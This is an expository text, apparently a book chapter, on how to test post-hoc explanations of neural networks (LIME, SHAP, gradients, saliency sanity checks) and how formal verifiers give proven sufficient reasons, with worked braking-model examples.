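A curve can also describe a model correctly without showing reviewers what caused its shape, even if they notice every detail, and experiments are needed to test how reliably they do. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the sample. The researchers propose retraining the model on another sample of patients to see whether the jump at 86 persists.

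## How to test an explanation computed after training

People can't read a large neural network directly, as they can the curves of an additive model, so developers often run a second program to explain the network. Each kind of program supports a different claim about the network, and developers have to identify that claim before they can test it.

### What the main methods compute

The small linear model that Lipton gave as an example of a local explanation is called a *local surrogate*, and LIME is the best-known method for making one. It records the network's output for many altered copies of the input, then fits the linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. For a photograph, it makes the copies by blanking out patches. The fitted model predicts the network's outputs on the altered copies with an error that the engineer can measure.

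*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. SHAP, the most widely used software for calculating them, treats the model's inputs as players and its output as the payout. The value for input j is

Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The quantity v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others take values drawn from the data. Some versions set the others to a fixed baseline instead. The second bracket is the change in v from adding input j to S, and the first is a weight that makes every order of adding the inputs count equally. The values computed for all the inputs add up to the difference between this output and the average output.

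Twenty inputs form over a million sets of inputs, so the software usually works from a sample of them. The standard version draws the missing inputs without regard to the ones it has fixed, so some of the averages include impossible cases, such as a pregnant 90-year-old. A Shapley value therefore describes an average over real and artificial cases.

The *gradient* gives the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly, so it supports claims only about very small changes. Many heat maps start from it, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the main variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. Guided Backpropagation discards negative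 values as it works back through the network. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, a coarse grid of detected patterns, so it highlights regions instead of single pixels.

A *counterfactual* is an altered input that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income. On its own, it establishes the decision for only that altered input. If a program has also proved that no smaller change alters the decision, then every input closer to the original than the counterfactual receives the original decision.

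*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight post-hoc explanation methods, including LIME, a standard form of SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all fit a simple function to the model near an input. They differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error of the fit. A supplier who names the method without these settings has not fully specified what the explanation claims.

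*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) repeats the earlier objection that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. This is a fair criticism of LIME but a less fair one of the gradient, which is an exact but very narrow property of the network.

### Correct attributions for one braking model

Suppose a car's braking software receives a reading *a* from a radar and a reading *b* from a camera. Both lie between 0 and 1, and higher readings mean stronger evidence of an obstacle. The software outputs max(a, b), the larger of the two, and the car brakes if the output is 0.5 or more. At one moment the radar reads 1 and the camera reads 0.9, so the output is 1 and the car brakes. The baseline for both sensors is 0.

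| Method | Radar, camera | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | If the readings change very slightly, the output follows the radar and ignores the camera |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 0 | As both readings rise in proportion from zero, the radar accounts for the whole rise in output |
| Setting one input to zero | 0.1, 0 | Losing the radar lowers the output by 0.1, and losing the camera does not lower it |
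| Shapley values | 0.55, 0.45 | Each sensor's contribution, averaged over both orders of adding them |
| Linear surrogate, all readings from 0 to 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | The best straight-line fit across the full range gives the sensors equal weight |

The Shapley calculation starts with both sensors at zero. If the radar comes first, it adds 1 and the camera then adds nothing. If the camera comes first, it adds 0.9 and the radar adds the remaining 0.1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 for the radar and (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 for the camera.

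All these numbers are correct, but they could easily mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the car would still brake with a dead sensor. If the radar fails, the car still brakes, because max(0, 0.9) is 0.9. The engineer might expect otherwise, because the gradient seems to show that the car relies on its radar alone. The Shapley values suggest that the sensors contribute almost equally, but they don't show whether either sensor would be enough on its own.

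The figures from setting one input to zero come closest to an answer. If the engineer also knows that the output was 1 and the threshold is 0.5, she can subtract 0.1 and see that the car would still brake. But this holds only for the readings at that moment. If the camera had read 0.2, losing the radar would have left an output of 0.2, and the car would not have braked. The formula gives the answer for every case, which is that the car brakes whenever at least one sensor reads 0.5 or more.

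The surrogate, by contrast, is wrong when both sensors read 0.4. Its full equation, 1/6 + a/2 + b/2, predicts an output of 0.57 and braking, but the real output is 0.4 and the car does not brake. A surrogate fitted only to readings very close to the original pair would have weights of 1 and 0, like the gradient, and would instead wrongly predict the effect of a dead radar.

A car that doesn't brake when either sensor fails could produce the same Shapley values. Suppose a second model outputs a × (b + 0.1). For a radar reading of 1 and a camera reading of 0.9, it outputs 1, as the first model did. With the radar alone it outputs 0.1, and with the camera alone it outputs 0. Its Shapley values are therefore also 0.55 and 0.45. A certifier who received only the output and the Shapley values could not tell the two cars apart.

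### Randomising the network's weights

An engineer can compare an explanation of a two-input model with the model's formula. A network that recognises photographs has no formula that she could usefully read, and many researchers used to judge heat maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that judging heat maps this way could be badly misleading.

The main test starts with a trained network and its heat map for one image. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and draws a new map after each step. This erases what the network learned, so a map that describes what it learned should change greatly. In a second test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The network can memorise the shuffled labels (in one experiment, it passed 95 per cent accuracy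 on the training images) but does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on correct labels.

The experiments used a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained model but can still trace a convincing outline of a bird from a photograph of one.

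With integrated gradients, people could still make out the bird in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, because the method multiplies by the pixel values and so retains features of the photograph. But the positive and negative scores had become scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map, which takes account of signs, fell almost to zero. Whether the map counts as changed depends on the measure, so a developer who repeats the test should choose the measure beforehand.

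Later researchers have kept the test and clarified what passing it shows. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Passing is far from sufficient, because a program that turned the network's weights into meaningless coloured dots would pass easily, since different weights would give different dots. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects in images, a task closer to the runway detector's than naming a bird is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used weight randomisation on a newer type of image network and reported that its maps changed substantially, although they appeared more similar on one measure of correlation than on another.

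A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. If the heat maps for a runway detector stay the same after its weights are replaced with random values, they cannot show what the detector learned about runways. The developer can run this test in an afternoon and drop the method if it fails.

### Planting a fault to see whether the explanation reveals it

A method that passes the randomisation tests may still miss an important fault in a network. To measure this, researchers need a network with a known fault, and the simplest way to get one is to create the fault themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. They added a signal (a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background)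 to the training images of one class only.

The researchers then checked whether the network had learned to rely on the signal. They added the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how often it switched them to the marked class. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of the images, and healthy if it switched less than 10 per cent for every signal.

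The tag is visible and in one place, so the correct heat map for a faulty network highlights only the tag. The researchers scored each actual map by its similarity to this correct one. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderate similarity, and scores above 0.75 mean high similarity. The table gives the results for images that contain the tag.

| Method | Bone age: faulty network | Bone age: healthy network | Dog breeds: faulty network | Dog breeds: healthy network |
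|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps for faulty networks highlighted the tag, but so did many of the maps for healthy ones. For dog breeds, the healthy network's gradient maps were slightly closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. A bright tag on a map was therefore little help in telling whether a network was faulty. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests, scored highest on both the faulty and the healthy networks. This fits its resemblance to an edge detector, since a printed tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it.

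All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A blur affects a whole region, so there is no object to highlight. The same can be true of real shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which a doctor may be unable to locate on the film.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may have only untagged images to study. The researchers therefore compared the maps of faulty and healthy networks on normal images, and concluded that the methods would not alert her. Their scores support this less clearly than their wording suggests. For bone age, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the two networks' maps were not very alike. But the engineer usually has only one network, and even with both, she could not tell from a difference between their maps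 of an untagged hand that the cause was a tag.

In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a network for naming dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Without explanations or any warning about spurious signals, people gave the faulty network a median of 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 3 for the faulty network and 4 for the healthy one, so the maps made people hesitate about the faulty network, but not enough to reject it. Concept-based methods measure how far the output depends on a concept the user has chosen. Among people who knew about the possible spurious signals, only those using such a method gave the faulty network a median below 3.

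*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged the pessimistic conclusion soon afterwards. It proposed a measure for comparing all types of explanation when nobody knows the signal in advance, and argued that some types may be effective. The dispute is partly about what counts as detection. A statistical comparison can pick up traces of a shortcut in explanations that a person looking at one network's heat maps misses.

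### Retrained models and redundant inputs

Developers often retrain a network, and an explanation of the old version may not apply to the new one. *Signal or noise?* tested this for networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks had the same data and task but different random starting weights, and all performed well. The average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. It was only 0.57 even for recognising a normal rhythm, for which few parts of the recording should matter.

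Two networks can reach the same answer in different ways, so these differences do not prove that the maps were unfaithful. But a map for one version is weak evidence about the next, even if both versions score equally well on the test set. The study also found the maps too vague for doctors. A highlight on one wave of the heartbeat could refer to its height, its shape or the interval it belongs to.

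Redundancy between inputs is one source of instability. If a radar and a laser scanner always agree, one network may learn to use the radar and another the scanner, with the same results. In a preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They say the order of a correlated pair is as random as a coin flip. They propose averaging SHAP values over many trained models, which should give a more stable ranking. But the average describes the whole group of models, and a car contains only one of them. If that model relies on the radar alone, an average that divides the credit equally between the radar and the scanner could hide the danger of a radar failure.

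A faithful attribution can also mislead people about the world. Suppose rain adds clutter to a car's radar readings, and the car's model subtracts a rain gauge's reading to remove the clutter. The gauge's reading contains no information about whether a pedestrian is in the road, but the model uses it, so a faithful attribution gives it weight. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give importance to suppressors.

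An attribution that marks the gauge as important correctly describes what the model computes. But a reader who takes "important" to mean "related to pedestrians" will see a spurious correlation, and she may delete the gauge and make the car less safe in rain. An attribution cannot show which reading is right, because that depends on how rain affects radar.

### What an attribution cannot reveal about the model

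The experiments so far leave open whether better methods could solve the problem. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that a large family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, has a limit that better software cannot remove. The methods in this family are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each.

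Suppose a model's only input is a car's speed, and its estimate of risk is 0.2 at the baseline speed and 0.8 at the current speed. Completeness requires the attribution for speed to equal the difference, 0.6. At the current speed, the estimate could still be rising with speed, or it could have peaked at a lower speed and be falling. The attribution is 0.6 in both cases, so it can't show whether slowing down a little would reduce the estimated risk.

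Any rule for guessing from the attribution must give the same answer for both models. If it correctly labels some share of the rising models as rising, it also mislabels the same share of the matching falling models, so it does no better than a coin flip. For models with many inputs, the proof can use linearity to add a part that depends on one input alone, and the same problem then appears for that input.

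The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain both members of such a pair, as neural networks easily are, and a baseline outside the small region the engineer is asking about. It shows that these methods can fail to beat guessing, but they may still often beat it on the networks people actually train. A developer who relies on such a method has to show that it works for their network.

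Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. In the speed example, the gradient would give the right direction immediately, because the question was about a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from such mismatches that, once the task is defined, evaluating the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can work better than an elaborate attribution. For example, an engineer who wants to know what the braking model does when the radar is dead should set the radar input to zero and run the model.

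### When one local explanation carries information

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether an engineer who already knows a model's output for one input can learn anything more about the model from the explanation.

One way to test an explanation is to check whether it narrows the set of possible models. The test starts with a class F of all the models that the engineer considers plausible, given what she knows. Some of these models give the observed output for the input in question, and a smaller group within them would also have produced the observed explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the smaller group is less complex than the larger one.

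They measure complexity by how well a class can fit random labels:

Rₙ(F) = E [ sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The xᵢ are n randomly drawn inputs, and each σᵢ is a label of +1 or −1 chosen by coin toss. The symbol "sup" means the best match to these labels that any model f in the class achieves, and E averages over all the draws. If a class can fit any labels, the engineer can infer almost nothing about untested inputs from knowing that the class contains the real model.

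For a linear model, the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be, because only one line passes through a known point with a known slope. But if the line may have tiny, steep ripples, the slope at one point describes the ripple and not the line. The proof for differentiable functions in general uses the same idea. Any function that fits the random labels can be bent in a tiny region around the explained input until its slope there matches the explanation, without changing its values at the labelled points. The explanation therefore does not usefully narrow down the possible functions.

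SHAP uses much more of the input space, so it requires a different argument. If every input is a continuous measurement, the SHAP values for one case depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with it, which new cases almost never do. A very deep decision tree can therefore divide the space so finely that it fits any labels on new cases while keeping the required SHAP values for the original case.

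The paper has no single main theorem, but its results follow a pattern.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function with bounded outputs | Gradients are bounded and change slowly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| A changed input that gets a different decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |
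| The nearest such input | – | The program has really found the nearest, even for very flexible models |
| A rule with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| A rule with no exceptions | – | The rule covers some share of cases, even for trees of any depth |

The researchers assume that outputs are bounded and, for most of the results, that data can occur throughout the input space. They also assume that the software calculates every explanation exactly, which favours the explanations. The limited-depth results for SHAP and for rules with exceptions apply once n is large enough. The researchers say that if each explanation in a set is uninformative, so is the whole set. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) is about settings where a provider with something to hide can manipulate explanations.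 The researchers' results hold even if the developer is honest.

For an additive model, which is readable as a set of curves, the SHAP value of an input is the height of its curve at the patient's value, measured from the curve's average. This is about as faithful as an explanation can be. Yet if the curves can take any shape, the SHAP values for a 70-year-old do not show what the model does at 71. A doctor can see the model's behavior at both ages from the full curve, so SHAP values for one patient cannot replace the plotted curves, even when every value is correct.

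Real networks are not arbitrary functions. A certifier knows how the developers trained the network and how it performed on thousands of images, so her class of plausible models is much smaller than the classes in the table. But this knowledge helps her only if it narrows down how the network can behave between the tested images, and a good test score alone does not do that. The researchers also admit that they can tell only whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is or how simple a model has to be in practice.

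The definition can also count a correct local fact as uninformative. At the moment in the example, a slight change in the camera reading would not have altered the braking model's output, and the gradient correctly shows this. Günther and colleagues would still call the gradient uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because it does not show how the model behaves on other inputs. The local fact may be all an accident investigator wants, but a certifier also needs to know about the model's behaviour on those other inputs.

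The researchers find it hard to imagine that current local explanations would be appropriate for auditing or regulating high-risk uses, and they specifically mention the EU's AI Act. They make an exception if the developer can assert that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs.

### What a developer would have to add

A gradient or a heat map lacks a stated range over which it holds. One way to supply that range is to limit how quickly the gradient can change. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then moving the input a distance d changes the output by the amount the gradient predicts, with an error of at most βd²/2.

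Suppose a smooth braking model outputs 0.8, its gradient for haze is −0.5, and β, the limit on how fast that gradient can change, is 1. The car brakes when the output is above 0.5. If haze increases by 0.2, the predicted output is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, with an error of at most 0.02. The output is therefore at least 0.68, and the car still brakes. If haze increases by 0.5, the predicted output is 0.55, with an error of up to 0.125. The output could then be as low as 0.425, so the engineer cannot tell whether the car will brake. Without β, the engineer could not bound the error and so could not tell in either case.

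Developers may be unable to prove such a limit for the whole model, but they can sometimes prove one near a particular input. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *locally stable* if it comes with a radius and a limit on how much it can vary within that radius. They show that a locally stable gradient is informative for any differentiable model whose gradients have a known upper limit.

The gradient of the model that outputs max(a, b) can jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) where the two readings are equal. For readings of 1 and 0.9, the nearest such point is about 0.07 away, so the developer can say that the gradient is exactly (1, 0) within a distance of 0.07. The engineer then knows not to apply this gradient to a dead radar, which is a distance of 1 away.

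A counterfactual becomes informative if the developer proves that it is the nearest one. To stop this car from braking, both readings have to fall below 0.5, which moves the input a distance of about 0.64, so any smaller disturbance leaves the decision unchanged. Most software stops at some nearby input with a different decision without proving that it is the nearest, so its results do not rule out a smaller change that would alter the decision.

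A rule used as an explanation needs a guarantee that it has no exceptions. "If the radar reads at least 0.5, the car brakes" holds for every camera reading, including zero. Such a rule gives a *sufficient reason*, a set of input values that fixes the decision. If a rule holds in only 99 per cent of sampled cases, the remaining 1 per cent may include every case with a dead camera.

Outside auditors have more difficulty because they may be unable to inspect the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves bounds on how many decisions and explanations auditors need if they can only collect them and check them for consistency. The number can be large because each explanation may apply to very few cases. If an explanation covers a tenth of the range of each of ten independent inputs, its region contains one ten-billionth of the possible cases. Two customers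 would almost never fall in the same region, so the auditors would have nothing to compare.

### Using explanations to look for faults

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can accept most of these criticisms and reply that they use explanations to find faults, then rely on a later test for evidence. In a well-known early demonstration, LIME showed that a network was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. An engineer can check this without LIME by showing the network pictures of wolves on grass.

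In 2020, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported that AI systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on shortcuts instead of signs of illness. The systems appeared accurate on data like their training data but did worse on X-rays from new hospitals. The worse results showed that something was wrong, and explanation methods helped the researchers find out what the systems were relying on. Developers could then look for a remedy in how they had collected the data.

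This case is consistent with the experiments with planted signals, which found that explanations can pick out a visible signal if the investigator knows what to look for. Someone who already has disappointing results from a new hospital, and who knows that X-rays carry labels and markers, has a fair idea of what to look for, unlike an engineer who has good results and suspects nothing.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose a shortcut affects one image in 500, and an engineer studies the heat maps of 200 images. She has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no affected image. If the heat maps highlight the shortcut in half of the affected images, and she notices half of those highlights, her chance of finding it is only about 10 per cent.

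Developers can measure these chances for their own system. For the runway detector, they might train 20 copies on images in which brown grass always accompanies a runway on the left, and 20 copies on normal images. They would check that the first group uses grass colour, then give reviewers the heat maps without saying which copies are faulty or what the fault might be. Suppose the reviewers flag 16 of the 20 faulty copies and 10 of the 20 healthy ones.

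If about one real detector in ten has such a fault, the reviewers would flag 8 faulty and 45 healthy detectors out of 100. Only 15 per cent of the flagged detectors would have the fault. Of the 47 they passed, 2 would have it, so passing the review reduces the risk of a fault from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. That reduction is useful, but far from the assurance that the developer of a landing aid needs. The figures also apply only to faults as visible as grass colour. For faults like a background blur, the developers would have to repeat the exercise, and the published results suggest that the reviewers would do worse.

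Once someone suspects that grass colour affects the outline, the developers can test this without the heat maps by recolouring the grass in their test images and counting how often the outline moves to another strip.

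## How to obtain explanations that come with a proof

Engineers who recolour the grass in their test images learn how the runway detector treats only the colours they tried. A *verifier*, a program that proves a statement about a network or finds a counterexample, can cover every colour in a stated range at once. Such a proof needs no explanation of the network. But by running a verifier on a series of statements, engineers can also find which inputs were enough to determine a decision, and prove that they were.

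### What Katz and colleagues proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, so developers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right.

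Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues checked these networks against ten requirements in *Reluplex* (2017). One was that the network must advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. "Near" and "from the left" stood for intervals of distance and angle, so the requirement covered infinitely many encounters. The verifier proved that the network they checked met it. Another requirement was that if the aircraft have a large vertical separation and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network must repeat that advice or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The verifier found an encounter in which the network advised something else.

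Some of their runs took many hours, and a few ended without an answer. The same networks are now a standard test for verifiers. In 2026, an annual competition allowed an average of about two minutes for each of 186 questions about these networks.

### How a verifier splits cases

Most networks that verifiers handle are built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, x), which is its input x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The rest of the network only multiplies by constants and adds. If the set of units with positive inputs is known, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can find its smallest and largest outputs.

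The braking model from the earlier example fits this form because max(a, b) equals b + max(0, a − b), which is a network with a single ReLU unit. Braking requires an output of at least 0.5. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the car brakes whenever the radar reading *a* is at least 0.5, whatever the camera reading *b*.

The verifier starts with a rough estimate. Since *a* lies between 0.5 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 1, a − b lies between −0.5 and 1, so the ReLU unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. Adding *b* gives an output between 0 and 2. The estimate is inconclusive because its lower limit is below 0.5. That limit is too low because it combines a camera reading of 0 with a ReLU output of 0, which can't occur together when the radar reads at least 0.5.

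The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If *a* is at least *b*, the output is *a*, which is at least 0.5. If *a* is less than *b*, the output is *b*, which is greater than *a* and so greater than 0.5. The car brakes in both cases, which completes the proof.

Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 units, can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can still check such networks because they rarely need to split every unit. Katz and colleagues' method first ignored the rule linking each unit's input to its output, repaired any violations it found, and split a unit only when repairs kept failing. Many current tools use *branch and bound*, as in the braking example. They compute a rough bound, search for a counterexample, and split a unit only if both are inconclusive. In the worst case, the number of cases still grows exponentially,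 so every tool has a time limit and may return "unknown".

### The networks and properties that verifiers now attempt

The competition's problems give an idea of the current range of neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported on 30 sets, with 553 networks and 3,618 questions. The table describes six of these sets.

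| Task | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | What the tool must prove or refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 5 | Safety requirements over ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | The steering command stays close to a simple linear formula |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The estimate is stable, moves in the right direction, or stays within an expected range |
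| Naming objects with a small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The answer stays the same if each value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Naming objects with a residual network | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The answer survives small changes to the image |
| Naming objects with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | The answer survives changes to the chosen pixels |

Tools attempted these problems, but a tool may run out of time on many of them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a question about one pixel in a very large network may be easier than one about every pixel in a small network. The vision transformers, a type of network related to those behind chatbots, had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so a proof that their answers are stable would be of little use in a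 car.

Most questions about images concern *local robustness*, meaning that the decision stays the same for all inputs close to a given one. The component-life task, which Collins Aerospace proposed as a realistic case for future avionics, has a wider range of properties. One requires the estimate to move in the right direction when measurements shift by 5 to 20 per cent from a recorded case. Another, not tied to a recorded case, requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in stated ranges. Engineers can write such rules because they know what the measurements mean.

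### What makes a set of inputs sufficient

A sufficient reason fixes the decision whatever the other inputs do within their stated ranges. To define it formally, let x be the input, with values x₁ to xₙ, let Dᵢ be the stated range of input i, and let f be the model's decision. A set S of inputs is a sufficient reason for f(x) if

f(z) = f(x) for every z in which zᵢ = xᵢ for each i in S, and zᵢ lies in Dᵢ for every other i

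The set of all inputs always meets this condition but explains nothing, so researchers look for a *minimal* sufficient reason, from which no input can be dropped without breaking the condition.

The ranges are part of the explanation. If Dᵢ is everything the sensor can report, S guarantees the decision whatever the other sensors report. For images, researchers usually let each free pixel change by at most a small ε, because a handwritten 3 with most pixels completely free can become an 8. De Palma and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, call a sufficient reason with this limit a "robust explanation". In their digit images, brightness runs from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.25 lets a pixel of brightness 0.5 vary from 0.25 to 0.75.

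### The deletion algorithm

The simplest way to find a minimal sufficient reason starts with every input fixed at its actual value and tries to free them one at a time:

1. Choose an order for the inputs.
2. Free the next input, so that it can take any value in its range, along with the inputs already freed.
3. Ask the verifier whether any combination of the free inputs changes the decision.
4. If none does, leave the input free. If one does, fix the input at its actual value again.
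5. Go on to the next input. When the list is finished, the fixed inputs are a minimal sufficient reason.

A single pass is enough. The algorithm keeps an input fixed only if the verifier finds a combination of values that changes the decision once that input is free. After that, the algorithm only frees more inputs, so the same combination is still possible at the end, and dropping the input from the reason would let the decision change.

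In the braking example, the radar reads 1 and the camera reads 0.9. Suppose the algorithm tries freeing the radar first. With the camera fixed at 0.9, the output is at least 0.9 for any radar reading from 0 to 1, so the radar stays free. The algorithm then tries freeing the camera too, but the car doesn't brake if both sensors read 0, so it fixes the camera again and returns the reason "camera = 0.9". If it had tried the camera first, it would have freed the camera and returned "radar = 1", because either reading alone is enough to make the car brake.

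This answers the question about a dead sensor that the attributions couldn't answer. The second braking model, a × (b + 0.1), had the same output and Shapley values as the first. If the algorithm frees its radar, a reading of 0 gives an output of 0, and if it frees the camera, a reading of 0 gives 0.1. The car doesn't brake in either case, so the only minimal reason contains both sensors, and a certifier can tell the two cars apart.

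A minimal reason may not be the smallest one. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke, or if there is both heat and gas, and all three are present. Smoke alone is a sufficient reason. But if the algorithm tests smoke first, it lets smoke vary, because heat and gas keep the alarm on, and it then has to keep both of those fixed. The resulting reason, heat and gas, is correct, but an engineer who reads it as the complete explanation will overlook the role of smoke.

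The reason "camera = 0.9" applies only when the camera reads exactly 0.9, which almost never recurs. The engineer can widen the reason by having the verifier check an interval. "Camera at least 0.5" also guarantees braking and covers half of all possible readings.

### Shapley values and irrelevant inputs

Sufficient reasons also give "relevant" a strict meaning. João Marques-Silva and colleagues call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Since 2023, they have argued that Shapley values, even when computed exactly, can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. They found examples by searching through functions of a few yes-or-no inputs.

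A robot's speed control shows the same pattern with two inputs. In maintenance mode, the robot moves at speed 1 whether or not its sensor detects a person. Otherwise, it moves at speed 4 if the area is clear and stops if the sensor detects a person. Suppose maintenance mode is on and someone is nearby, so the speed is 1. Maintenance mode alone is a sufficient reason for that speed, so the sensor reading is irrelevant.

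To calculate the Shapley values, we assume all four combinations are equally likely, so the average speed is (1 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 1.5.

| What is known | Average speed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 |
| Maintenance mode is on | 1 |
| A person is present | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Maintenance mode changes the average by −0.5 if it comes first and by +0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the mean of the two, is zero. The sensor changes the average by −1 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The Shapley values therefore give all the credit to the sensor, which made no difference, and none to maintenance mode, which fixed the speed.

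Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the values correctly measure how average speed changes as inputs become known. Learning that a person is nearby does lower the average if the mode is unknown. The formula does not guarantee that an input with a value of zero is "irrelevant" in the sense used by Marques-Silva and colleagues. Defenders can also point out that relevance ignores frequency. An input that matters in only one combination out of a million can still be relevant, and someone who wants to know what usually affects a model's outputs may prefer an average.

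Both replies are fair, but neither helps an engineer who needs to know whether the robot would keep its speed if the sensor failed. The dispute is also partly about which quantity the formula divides. If a set of inputs counts as 1 when it fixes the decision and 0 when it doesn't, maintenance mode gets a Shapley value of 1 and the sensor gets 0. Marques-Silva and colleagues have proposed changes of this kind. The software must then determine whether a set fixes the decision, a difficult problem that sampled averages avoid.

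### When the verifier returns "unknown"

The deletion algorithm needs a yes or no answer from the verifier at every step, but on large networks the verifier often runs out of time. When that happens, it is safe to assume the decision might change and keep the input fixed. The result is still a sufficient reason, but it may not be minimal.

De Palma and Urban give an example of this with a network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements. The algorithm frees the first five measurements, and the verifier finds that freeing the sixth can change the decision. The verifier runs out of time on the seventh. With the seventh fixed, the algorithm can free the eighth, but the verifier runs out of time again on the ninth. The explanation contains measurements 6, 7 and 9, but nobody knows whether 7 and 9 are necessary.

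Their alternative is to label the seventh measurement "unknown" and let it keep varying in later questions. With the seventh also varying, the verifier now finds changes of decision for both the eighth and the ninth. The explanation becomes measurements 6, 7, 8 and 9, with only 7 marked as unknown. These four measurements together are a proven sufficient reason, because the verifier had already shown that varying the first five does not change the decision.

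This version separates inputs linked to an actual change of decision from those for which the verifier reached no answer, but it is easy to read too much into the labels. For the same patient and network, the eighth measurement was free to vary in one explanation and appears decisive in the other. The counterexample for the eighth measurement relies on the seventh varying too, so it doesn't prove that the eighth is needed when the seventh is fixed.

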